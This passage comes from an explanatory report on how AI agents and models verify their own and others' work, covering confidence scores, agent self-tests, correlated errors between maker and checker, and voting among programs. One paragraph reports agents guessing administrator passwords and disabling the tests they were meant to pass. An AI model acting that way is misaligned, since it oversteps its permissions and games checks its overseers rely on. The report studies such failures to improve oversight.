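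Unlike competition problems, open problems don't come with a known standard of proof or a solution that fits in a few hours' work. Few of them resemble the Game of 24, because the vast majority call for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a program can check (*FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). *FrontierMath Erdős* also describes another benchmark that is graded entirely by hand, in which a pool of thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submitted proofs, with two or three referees for each.

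According to *Turing Agent* (2026), the research agents Danus and Ansatz nevertheless accept intermediate claims after a language model reviews them, without formal proof checking. An error that passes this review can then become a premise for later work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes another system, OSVerify, in which one agent flags possible errors in a proof and a second agent checks them. Like DeepSeek's meta-verifier, the second agent can remove false alarms, but it can't catch an error that the first agent missed.

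### Confidence in an answer

A model's verdict can also be a degree of confidence, which lets an operator send doubtful cases to a person. A common measure is P(True). The operator shows the model a question and its own answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads off the probabilities the model gives to "True" and "False" as its next word. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, computes

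P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ_F − ℓ_T)),

where ℓ_T and ℓ_F are the model's raw scores for the two words, after combining variants such as "true" and "TRUE". This is the probability of "True" as a share of the two words' total. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, P(True) is 0.75.

Phalod tested five small open models on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which requires reasoning and general knowledge, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The main baseline was a confidence score based on the average log-probability of the tokens in the chosen answer. AUROC here is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

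On ARC-Challenge, P(True) raised Qwen-7B's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.89, and two other models gained about 0.21. If an operator accepted only the half of Qwen-7B's answers with the highest P(True), 12% of those would be wrong, compared with 36% if the operator chose by average log-probability.

The results on TruthfulQA were much weaker. Qwen-7B's AUROC rose only from 0.59 to 0.67, and TinyLlama's fell from 0.56 to 0.36, so it was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. For Qwen-1.5B, rewording the question changed the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.62. A model that has learned a popular misconception will probably endorse it again when asked to check, although Phalod cautions that the two sets of questions differ in other ways.

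P(True) also requires a second query, and the total log-probability of an answer, which the model has already computed, sometimes did better. It reached an AUROC of 0.74 for Qwen-7B on TruthfulQA, higher than P(True), but on ARC-Challenge it reached 0.75, well below P(True).

One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, was distilled from a reasoning model, and P(True) lowered its AUROC on both sets. This is weak evidence about reasoning models, because Phalod took the verdict from the model's next word, without letting it reason first. The model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge was only 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

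### Which claims from 2023 still hold

Models can now find errors in their own reasoning well in planning puzzles with explicit rules and in competition mathematics, so the general claim that they can't is out of date. Tsui's experiments suggest the same for simple slips, since models trained to reason had only small blind spots for errors in their own replies. But none of this work repeats Huang's experiment on a current reasoning model, so it doesn't show that a vague request to review an answer has become useful.

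The claim is better supported for factual errors. In experiments by Chen, Wei and colleagues on harmful self-preference, long reasoning nearly removed a model's preference for its own wrong programs but hardly changed its preference for its own wrong factual answers.

Huang's warning about answer keys still applies, though the key is now used in training. DeepSeek's model checks its proofs without outside help when it runs, but it learned to do so from mathematicians' scores. Chen, Wang and colleagues likewise used known answers to reward correct judgments. A company that wanted to train a payment checker this way would need a large set of payments that people had already investigated and labelled.

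In the invoice example, a checker could follow a procedure to compare the amount, the order and the delivery record, much as Gemini checked each move in Blocksworld. But even a well-trained checker could not tell whether the supplier really changed banks by reasoning about a well-forged notice. It would need external evidence, such as confirmation from the supplier through a phone number already on file.

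## How well agents check their own work when they can run tests

An agent with access to a computer can check its work by running its program, opening the file it has just written or querying a database. The results are evidence from outside its own reasoning. But the agent decides what to test and what result to expect, so its work can pass its own tests and still be wrong.

### From the first solution to the final one

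*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Ten agents attempted each of the 89 tasks in TerminalBench 2.1 three times. The agents work by typing commands. One task, for example, is to complete an unfinished mathematical proof and compile it. The software that connected the models to the computer included no instruction to check their solutions.

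The final score can't show how well an agent checks its work, because the agent may have fixed some errors along the way. Luo and colleagues therefore reconstructed each agent's first complete solution:

1. Three language models read the record of an attempt and mark the earliest point at which the agent had a complete solution, right or wrong. They also classify the agent's first round of checks after that point as exposing an error, finding none, or giving no usable result. A vote settles most disagreements.
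2. A program repeats the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment.
3. The benchmark's official tests determine whether the reconstructed solution is right.
4. The researchers compare this result with the outcome of the agent's own checks, and with the official score of its final solution.

The replay gave a valid result in 98% of cases. The averages across the ten agents were:

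| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent tried to check | 99.53% |
| Wrong solutions in which the checks exposed an error | 61.43% |
| Error signals that came from a wrong solution | 92.65% |
| Right solutions that passed the checks | 90.25% |
| Passed solutions that were right | 51.52% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.36% |

Checking still raised the average share of correct solutions from 31.9% for first attempts to 57.3% for final ones. The agents differed most in repairing errors. Qwen3.5-9B repaired 24% of the errors it detected, while GLM-5.2 repaired 76%.

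The 61% covers only the first round of checks, so it understates what an agent eventually catches. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose 29 points after its first solution, but only about 19 of those points (0.51 × 0.50 × 0.75) came from errors it detected in the first round and then repaired. Most of the other 10 points must come from errors the first round missed.

In another respect, the 61% is generous. Luo and colleagues counted an error as detected if the computer's output clearly showed it, even if the agent overlooked it at first. They also counted a narrow check as a pass, such as confirming that a file existed. The labels are imperfect too. On 20 attempts that people had reviewed, the three labelling models got all the labels right in 77% to 87% of cases.

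Stronger agents usually detected a smaller share of their errors. Qwen3.5-9B solved 12% of tasks on its first attempt and detected 70% of its errors, while GPT-5.5 solved 49% and detected 50% of its errors. Weaker agents probably make more mistakes that crash a program, and running the program exposes those immediately.

Luo and colleagues also trained three small Qwen3.5 models to check their work better. Each model produced a first solution, and then the stronger GLM-5.2 took over to check and repair it. Training on GLM-5.2's part of the work raised the models' scores by 10 to 17 points. Training on tasks that GLM-5.2 had done entirely by itself raised them by only 1 to 9 points. Models seem to learn more from corrections of their own mistakes than from another model's corrections of its own.

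### What a pass is worth

The agents' checks passed 90% of right solutions, but only about half of the solutions that passed were right. This is because so many first solutions were wrong. If *a* is the share of solutions that are right at the start, *c* the share of right solutions that pass and *m* the miss rate, then

share of passes that are right = *a* × *c* / (*a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *m*).

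Here *c* is 0.90 and *m* is about 0.39, ignoring the 0.64% of checks that gave no usable result. Working backwards from the 51.52% gives an *a* of about 31%, close to the 31.93% that Luo and colleagues measured. Keeping *c* and *m* fixed shows how the same checker would perform with a better maker:

| Right at the start | Passes that are right | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 31.9% | 52% | 93% |
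| 90% | 95% | 41% |
| 95% | 98% | 25% |

The checker is equally good in every row. A pass always multiplies the odds that a solution is right by *c*/*m*, or about 2.3, but those odds start much higher when the maker is usually right. Alarms, however, are less reliable when the maker is usually right. The agents' error signals were 93% reliable largely because most solutions contained errors.

The last row matches the accounts-payable example, in which 50 of 1,000 proposed payments are bad. The checker would approve 19 of the bad payments and reject about 93 good ones, yet the company could truthfully report that 98% of approved payments were good. That percentage depends mostly on the maker, so the company should judge the checker by its miss rate.

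These rates might not hold with a better maker, whose remaining errors are probably harder to detect. If the miss rate rose to GPT-5.5's 50%, the checker would approve 25 of the bad payments.

### Tests that repeat the agent's mistake

Suppose the company asks an agent to write a program that pays suppliers 30 days after delivery, and the agent misreads this as 30 days after the invoice date. It writes a test in which an invoice dated 1 March is due on 31 March, and the program passes. The test shows that the program does what the agent intended, but not that the agent understood the request. A colleague who knew the goods had arrived on 5 March would expect payment on 4 April, and a test that checked for payment on that date would expose the mistake.

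*Coding Triangle* (2025) separates the choice of test inputs from the choice of expected results. When models wrote both, their programs' accuracy was up to 40% higher on these tests than on the real ones. When models generated random inputs and a known correct program supplied the expected results, the gap was at most 5%. This suggests that wrong expected results do more harm than poorly chosen inputs, although the inputs also differed between the two conditions.

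In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) examined 249 programs that failed independent tests after agents had checked and submitted them. The programs simulated physical structures, such as a plate bending under a load. In 28.5% of cases, the agent's tests contained the same error as its program. More often, the tests covered too few situations (73.1%) or checked only general consistency (70.3%), and many cases had several of these faults. The percentages are approximate because language models assigned the categories, and the first three judges agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 cases.

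A wrong test can also reject a correct program, and an agent that trusts the test may then break the program. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model wrote tests for a function that separates groups of brackets. The task's description didn't mention invalid input, but the model's tests required a particular error message for it, so they rejected the official solution. About seven in ten of the model's test suites ran normally but checked for the wrong behaviour, while fewer than one in ten failed to run.

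Writing more tests may not help agents solve more issues. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied six models on 500 real software issues. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. When the researchers changed the instructions of four models to encourage or discourage new test files, the number of issues each model solved changed by at most 13, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

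This is consistent with the gains Luo and colleagues found from checking, because an agent that writes no test files can still run the program, print values and use the project's existing tests. Imperfect tests can also help. *REAgent* (2026) reports better repairs of software issues with a method whose tests were correct 23% to 46% of the time, compared with 13% for tests a model wrote without the method.

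### Tests from someone else

A separate tester that works from the original request can avoid repeating the programmer's misreading of it. Hamdi and colleagues tried this with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, using one as the programmer and the other as the tester, and also with the roles swapped. The tester received the task's description and a compiled version of the program that it could run, but not the source code. It wrote its own tests, told the programmer what had gone wrong, and decided when to submit.

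The best configuration succeeded in all three attempts at a task an estimated 88.8% of the time, while no single agent exceeded 78.8%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a separate tester, because Hamdi and colleagues didn't run Fable 5.1 or Astra alone with the same tools. Still, one reason to use different models for programming and testing is that the best programmer may not write the best tests. When the models wrote programs and tests without running them, Fable 5.1 was the best of 15 models at programming, at 87.1%, but only 49.9% of its tests accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones, compared with 82.6% of Astra's.

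Even a short message from an outside check can help. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents 280 series of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 software projects. Each request built on the agent's code from the previous one. Tests based on the original developers' tests graded every step, but the agents could not see these tests or their results. When an agent had broken something and received no message, it repaired 8% to 30% of the newly failing tests during the next request, depending on the model. After a single message that verification had failed, it repaired 28% to 60%.

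The agents could not reliably have worked out for themselves that code was wrong. When Cuadron and Gupta asked the same ten models to judge finished code, half of it right and half wrong, the models were correct 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling an agent once which test had failed helped about as much as three rounds of telling it only that something was wrong.

Tests written by other people have gaps too. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), GPT-4o's code passed the projects' own test suites for 124 of 212 changes, but passing code was often wrong when inspected manually. In some cases, a model had returned the original code unchanged. Unchanged code can pass because a project's existing tests may not cover the behaviour that a change should add.

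### Before and after an irreversible action

Most of these agents could make a mistake, see the result and try again. A company can't test a £48,000 payment this way, because the test would send the money. If its checker detected 61% of bad payments before they were sent, it would stop about 31 of the 50. If it checked only afterwards, all 50 would be sent, and the company would have to try to recover the money from the 31 it found. For an irreversible action, only checks made beforehand can reduce the *m* in *p* × *m*.

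An agent that checks after acting can see what actually happened. A bank's confirmation, for example, might show that the account it paid belongs to someone other than the supplier. Finding this out quickly also limits the damage, since the agent may otherwise pay the next invoice to the same account. Cuadron and Gupta measured a similar effect in software. After an undetected mistake, agents failed the next request 9 to 19 percentage points more often than when they attempted the same request on the developers' code.

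False alarms also do less harm when work can be undone. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct code at random, about 98% of it still worked after the agents' unnecessary repairs. A false alarm before a payment delays the supplier's money and usually takes up a person's time.

### Trying to refute an action

A check made before an action has to rely on evidence that already exists. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, argue that agents usually look for the wrong kind. An agent splitting a restaurant bill might confirm the total and the guest list but miss a message in which one guest cancelled. Everything it checked was correct, but the action was still wrong. Their method, BlackSwan, instead tells the agent to look for evidence against any action that would change something:

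1. **Expect.** The agent states what the proposed action should accomplish.
2. **Suspect.** It lists up to five specific ways in which the action could be wrong, before gathering any new evidence.
3. **Test.** It looks for evidence on each suspicion, using only operations that read information, and marks the suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or deferred. Deferred means that the available evidence can't settle it.

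A single confirmed suspicion blocks the action, and the agent then drafts a replacement. For the £48,000 payment, the agent might expect the money to reach the supplier's real account and suspect that the notice came from an unfamiliar address. It could test that suspicion by comparing the address with earlier emails.

The main benchmark was AppWorld, in which an agent handles everyday requests using nine simulated apps. On its 417 harder tasks, Qwen3.5-27B completed 58.4% with no checking step and 84.7% with BlackSwan. ACCORD, which looks for evidence supporting an action, reached 69.8% according to its developers and 63.5% when Oh and colleagues rebuilt it. BlackSwan also raised the success rate from 38.1% to 50.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, the rate was already 98.8% and rose only to 99.5%.

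Oh and colleagues then tested the parts of the method separately on AppWorld's harder tasks, with the model's extended reasoning switched off:

| The agent looks for | Writes down what to test first | Decides what to test as it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the action | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Evidence for the action | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for evidence against the action helped only when the agent had to write down its suspicions first. Oh and colleagues suggest that an agent that raises doubts as it goes tends to raise only those it expects to resolve easily. With a written list, the agent also has to give a verdict on each suspicion, so it can't drop one without saying so.

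The agent tests its suspicions in the same conversation where it proposed the action, so this improvement doesn't require a fresh context. But the suspicions arrive in a user's message, which may make the model take them more seriously. Oh and colleagues did not test a fresh context, which might have helped further.

BlackSwan can't flag a missing action that the agent never proposes. Oh and colleagues partly addressed this with a separate check for unfinished work before the agent ends a task, but omissions remained the most common error, at 16 per 100 tasks. On three of the four models tested, agents using BlackSwan completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks as agents without checks, but at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost.

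Two of its rules would be dangerous for payments. A deferred suspicion doesn't block an action, so an agent that couldn't phone the supplier could defer its doubt about the new account and pay anyway. The agent also gets at most three chances to replace a blocked action, and then the last draft runs even if the agent has confirmed a suspicion about it. These rules keep an agent from getting stuck in a simulation, but a payment system should hold the payment in both cases.

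### Evidence that agents don't act on

An agent can find the right evidence and still fail to act on it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, call this the evidence–action gap. They added obstacles to 102 software repair tasks that agents could normally attempt. Some of these obstacles could be removed only with outside help. For example, an agent might have to fix code in a folder it has no permission to change.

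For each obstacle, the researchers defined in advance what evidence would show that the agent needed help. In the folder example, the system had to refuse the agent's edit, and the agent also had to either check who owned the folder or be refused when it tried to change the folder's permissions. A program then found the step at which each agent had this evidence. Agents could take up to 80 steps, and they could end a task honestly by reporting that they had not verified their work.

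Across eight models, agents obtained sufficient evidence in 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made an average of 39 more tool calls, and 34% of runs continued until they reached a limit. Some agents guessed administrator passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Every such unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had sufficient evidence. The program only checked whether the evidence had appeared in the agent's conversation, so some agents may not have understood it.

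Giving agents a tool to ask a person for help, with instructions on when to use it, reduced the share of runs that reached a limit from 34% to 6.7%. Among runs with sufficient evidence, the share with a later unsafe request fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. The tool occasionally made agents give up too early. In ten runs, an agent asked for help with a temporary fault that retrying would have cleared.

Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool, so Chen, Zhao and colleagues added a program that detected patterns such as a refused edit followed by a refused change of permissions. The program then reminded the agent to consider its remaining options and offered a partly completed request for help. On a separate set of tasks, this raised the share of runs in which the agent asked for help from 16% to 43%. When a request led to the obstacle being removed, the agent could finish the repair, and the success rate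 rose from 8% to 22%.

The accounts-payable company could use a similar program. If the checker looked up the sender of the bank notice and found that the address didn't match the supplier's record, the program could hold the payment and alert a person, even if the checker then approved it.

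## Errors shared by the maker and the checker

A checker can be impartial, work in a fresh context and have access to external evidence, and still make the same mistake as the maker. In the invoice example, both instances might assume that a notice quoting the right order number must come from the supplier. The checker would then approve the £48,000 payment without being lenient towards the maker. How often this happens depends on the checker's accuracy and on whether it errs on the same cases as the maker.

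### How correlation raises the miss rate

Suppose the maker errs on a share *p* of cases by proposing a bad action. The checker errs on a share *q* by giving the wrong verdict, either approving a bad action or rejecting a good one. Let *X* be 1 when the maker errs and 0 when it doesn't, and let *Y* be the same for the checker. The error correlation *ρ* is the covariance of *X* and *Y* divided by the product of their standard deviations. Because *X* and *Y* are always 0 or 1, their covariance is P(both err) − *pq*, and their variances are *p*(1 − *p*) and *q*(1 − *q*). Rearranging gives

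P(both err) = *pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

The first term is what independence predicts, and the second is the excess due to correlation. Both parties err only when the checker approves a bad action, so this probability is the *p* × *m* of bad actions that run. Dividing by *p* gives the miss rate:

*m* = *q* + *ρ*√(*q*(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)/*p*).

Suppose the accounts-payable agent proposes 1,000 payments and 100 of them are bad, so *p* is 10%. The values of *ρ* below are illustrative, not measured.

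| Checker | Error rate *q* | Correlation *ρ* | Bad payments approved, of 100 | Good payments rejected, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As accurate as the maker, with independent errors | 10% | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Second instance of the maker's model | 10% | 0.6 | 64 | 36 |
| Weaker model from another family | 25% | 0.1 | 38 | 212 |

If the maker and the checker each err on 10% of payments and their errors are independent, both err on 1% of payments, and the checker misses 10% of the maker's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both err on 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4% of payments, and the checker misses 64% of the maker's errors. A test of overall accuracy couldn't distinguish the two checkers, because both give the right verdict on 90% of payments. Staff who deal with rejected payments might even prefer the checker with correlated errors, because it raises fewer false alarms.

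The weaker model makes two and a half times as many errors as the second instance but stops 26 more bad payments. It also rejects 176 more good ones. This trade-off may be worthwhile if each payment is worth £48,000 and a phone call can clear a rejection, but probably not for stationery orders.

When the maker and checker have equal error rates, the formula simplifies to *m* = *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*q*. With *ρ* at 0.6, the checker in effect repeats 60% of the maker's errors and judges the rest independently. If a better model cut both error rates to 1% and *ρ* stayed the same, far fewer payments would be bad, but the checker would still miss about 60% of the bad ones.

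Correlations are hard to compare between pairs of models, because *ρ* can reach 1 only if the two error rates are equal. If the maker's error rate is 10% and the checker's is 25%, *ρ* is at most about 0.58, even when the checker misses every one of the maker's errors. The miss rate is therefore safer to compare.

### More votes from the same model

The company could run the checker several times and take a majority vote. If errors were independent, three runs that each miss 10% of bad payments would together miss only 2.8% (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³).

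Now suppose that 60 of the 100 bad payments deceive every instance of the model, and that each instance has an independent 10% chance of missing each of the other 40. A single instance misses 60 + 4 = 64, as in the table above. Extra votes help only with the 40:

| Votes | Missed if all errors are independent | Missed by instances of one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 64 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 61.1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 60.3 |

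Real payments won't divide so neatly into those that always fool the model and those that rarely do. An instance might catch some of the 60 one time in ten. If a single rejection blocked a payment, repeated checks would eventually stop these too, but they would also raise more false alarms. A majority vote would catch fewer of these payments than a single check, because three instances that each miss such a payment 90% of the time would together approve it 97% of the time.

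### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. Systems with two versions are closer to a maker and a checker. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. This protects trains only from errors that the two programs don't share.

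Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the specification with one another. After each program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

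Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This actually happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

Every common fault in the preliminary analysis affected programs from both universities, so the students' shared mistakes did not come from being taught together. For instance, a program can test whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them, which should be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

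Two parties' errors can be correlated just because some cases are harder than others. Suppose both parties never err on the easy half of their cases and err independently on 20% of the hard half. Each errs on 10% of all cases, but they both err on 2%, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were independent across all cases. This gives a *ρ* of 0.11. Some correlation is therefore likely between any two checkers, including people.

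Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson objected that some of these critics had described it inaccurately. The experiment's original conclusion was only that N-version programming, though it may still work, may be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume independence.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with the original specification. They combined five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

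They also calculated the correlation between the failures of each pair of programs, which is the same quantity as *ρ*. This was possible only for the 21 programs that failed at least once:

| | Same agent system | Different agent systems |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which both programs failed at least once | 52 | 158 |
| Failed on exactly the same inputs (*ρ* = 1) | 34 (65%) | 87 (55%) |
| Correlation of zero or below | 6 (12%) | 50 (32%) |

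Changing the agent system made unrelated failures more common, but more than half of the pairs still failed on identical inputs. Most of these failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

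Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that voting is useful. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote of three programs failed 131 times on average across all 17,296 possible groups. But one bad program caused 10,469 failures, more than half of the single programs' total, and the other two programs in a group can easily outvote it. Voting doesn't correct a mistake that most of the group shares, and the worst groups still failed 419 times. In the payment system, extra votes would likewise protect the company from an occasional careless check but not from a forgery that most of the voters accept.

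*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compares majority voting among programs from one model with voting among programs from different models. Twelve models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote programs for 224 contest problems, and the researchers discarded those that failed basic tests. Voting among three programs from one model achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have produced, and voting among five achieved 24%. Groups that mixed models achieved 44% at either size.

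Even so, the same-model groups were right more often, with a reliability of 0.94 for groups of five, compared with 0.91 for mixed groups of five. This is probably because strong models had more programs left after the basic tests and so supplied more of the same-model groups. A company that replaced some of a strong model's votes with votes from weak models could increase independence and still make more mistakes.

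Nogueira and colleagues also measured how far shared failures exceeded chance, using a *z*-score that equals *ρ*√(*T* − 1) for a problem with *T* tests. The average *z*-score for ordinary inputs was 2.04, which corresponds to a *ρ* of about 0.68 with ten tests per problem. For edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average was 3.39, which corresponds to a *ρ* of roughly 0.77. Much of the increase in *z*-score comes from having twice as many tests. These figures cover only pairs in which both programs had faults, so they would overstate *ρ* in the miss-rate formula, which also includes cases the maker gets right.

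The choice of model affected shared failures most, while the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. This suggests that a company can't make two instances of one model independent just by wording their instructions differently. But these prompts were for writing programs, and Bohnet and colleagues found that detailed instructions for checking can help a great deal.

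### How similar language models' mistakes are

Most direct comparisons of models' mistakes use multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 349 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. Each leaderboard had more than 12,000 questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

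On Helm, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

This agreement rate measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while *ρ* depends on how often they are wrong together. Both quantities matter for a checker that works out its own answer and approves only a matching one. If such a checker gets 70% of the maker's wrong cases wrong too, and agrees with the maker on 60% of those, it misses 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the errors. In the invoice example, there are only two accounts to choose from, so two instances that are both wrong must agree.

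Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. A shared architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed on their errors more often, even across companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

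In a third test, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well applicants' CVs fitted job descriptions, and treated human ratings as the truth. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. The true figure may be lower, because any quirk in a human rating makes all the models look wrong in the same direction.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether a judge approves more answers from models that resemble it. Their measure of similarity is

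*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the average probability that two models choose the same option. Expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they agree completely.

Nine judges then marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions as correct or incorrect, without an answer key. This is close to an approval check, because the judge sees one answer and gives a yes-or-no verdict. Every judge approved more answers from models that resembled it. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

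Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. If their written answers were as accurate as their multiple-choice ones, the judge must have approved at least 50% of the small Qwen model's wrong answers and at least 32% of the Llama model's. Shared mistakes could explain the difference, but so could the preference for familiar text that Wataoka and colleagues measured. Goel and colleagues caution that they found a correlation and did not show that similarity causes lenient verdicts.

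They also sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. This agrees with Kim and colleagues but seems to conflict with Nogueira and colleagues, who found that strong models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. However, Nogueira and colleagues counted programs that failed the same test, even if their outputs differed, while the other two studies counted matching answers.

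Even if stronger models make more similar mistakes, a stronger checker may still miss fewer errors. In the example with a *p* of 10%, the weaker outside model had a *q* of 25% and a *ρ* of 0.1, and missed 38% of errors. A stronger outside model with a *q* of 10% and a *ρ* of 0.2 would miss 28%.

### When a second model's check pays off

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, as checkers of their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. Twenty-one of the models, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, were post-trained, meaning that their developers had trained them further after the initial training on text. The other 16 were base models without that further training.

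The nine sets of problems were:

- school and competition mathematics (GSM8K and AIME)
- common-sense questions (CSQA)
- graduate-level science questions (GPQA)
- two groups of subjects from MMLU, one in science and technology and one in social science
- Sudoku puzzles with 12 empty cells
- small logic problems (3SAT), which ask for true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions
- multiplication of 4 × 4 matrices.

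Each checker received a problem and an answer, reasoned step by step, and judged the answer correct or incorrect. It was prompted to act as a teacher evaluating a student's answer. A model checking its own answer therefore did so in a fresh context, without being told that it had written the answer.

Lu and colleagues measured the benefit by verifier gain:

gain = share of approved answers that are right − share of all the maker's answers that are right.

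Suppose a maker is right 70% of the time, and a checker approves 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Then 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.18), or 79%, of approved answers are right, a gain of about 9 percentage points over the maker's own accuracy. If the checker approved only 30% of wrong answers, the gain would be 18 points. If it approved right and wrong answers equally often, there would be no gain, however accurate the maker was.

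Verifier gain predicts what happens if the maker keeps submitting new answers until the checker approves one. Lu and colleagues tested this on all 144 pairings of 12 models, with up to ten attempts per problem. The prediction was more accurate with ten attempts than with three, as expected, because the formula assumes unlimited attempts.

Self-verification gave the smallest gains. Checking answers from other models in the same family gave slightly larger ones, and checking answers from other families gave the largest. More accurate models did not benefit more from checking themselves. Compared with weaker models, they tended to approve a larger share of their own and their family's wrong answers, but they approved a slightly smaller share of other families' wrong answers. Lu and colleagues call this miss rate the false-positive rate, because they count an approval as a positive.

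The researchers suggest that strong reasoning models already check their answers while solving a problem. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", which appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. If a model has already corrected the errors it can recognise, most of the errors left when it checks again are ones it can't recognise.

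They also compared base and post-trained models in two Qwen families. Post-training improved problem-solving accuracy by an average of 8% for Qwen2.5 and 35% for Qwen3. In both families, it raised the miss rate in self-verification and lowered the gain from self-verification, but increased the gain from checking other families' answers, especially for Qwen3.

To measure similarity directly, Lu and colleagues converted 12 models' solutions into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and compared each maker's solutions with the checker's own. Checkers approved wrong answers more often when the solutions were more similar. In the 108 pairings of models from different families, gains also fell as similarity rose. Gains within families were too small to show a clear trend.

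Part of the contrast between strong and weak models could arise because Lu and colleagues averaged each checker's results over the makers it judged. When a strong model checks itself, the remaining errors are probably subtle. When it checks other families, many of the makers are weaker and their errors are probably easier to spot. Weaker makers also have more room to improve, since a maker that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points. A company choosing a checker needs instead to compare different checkers on the same maker.

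The study's definition of a model family could lead it to understate the benefit of a truly separate checker. It counted DeepSeek's models as a different family from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, although the tested versions are distilled models with Qwen in their names. If related models share errors, some of the cross-family pairings were less independent than they seem.

Gains also varied by type of problem. They were largest for Sudoku, 3SAT and the two sets of mathematics problems, and smaller for common-sense, science and social-science questions, where checking an answer requires much the same knowledge as producing one. A checker from another family might be more likely to flag the notice of new bank details, but it still couldn't confirm the change without contacting the supplier.

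### AI reviews on GitHub

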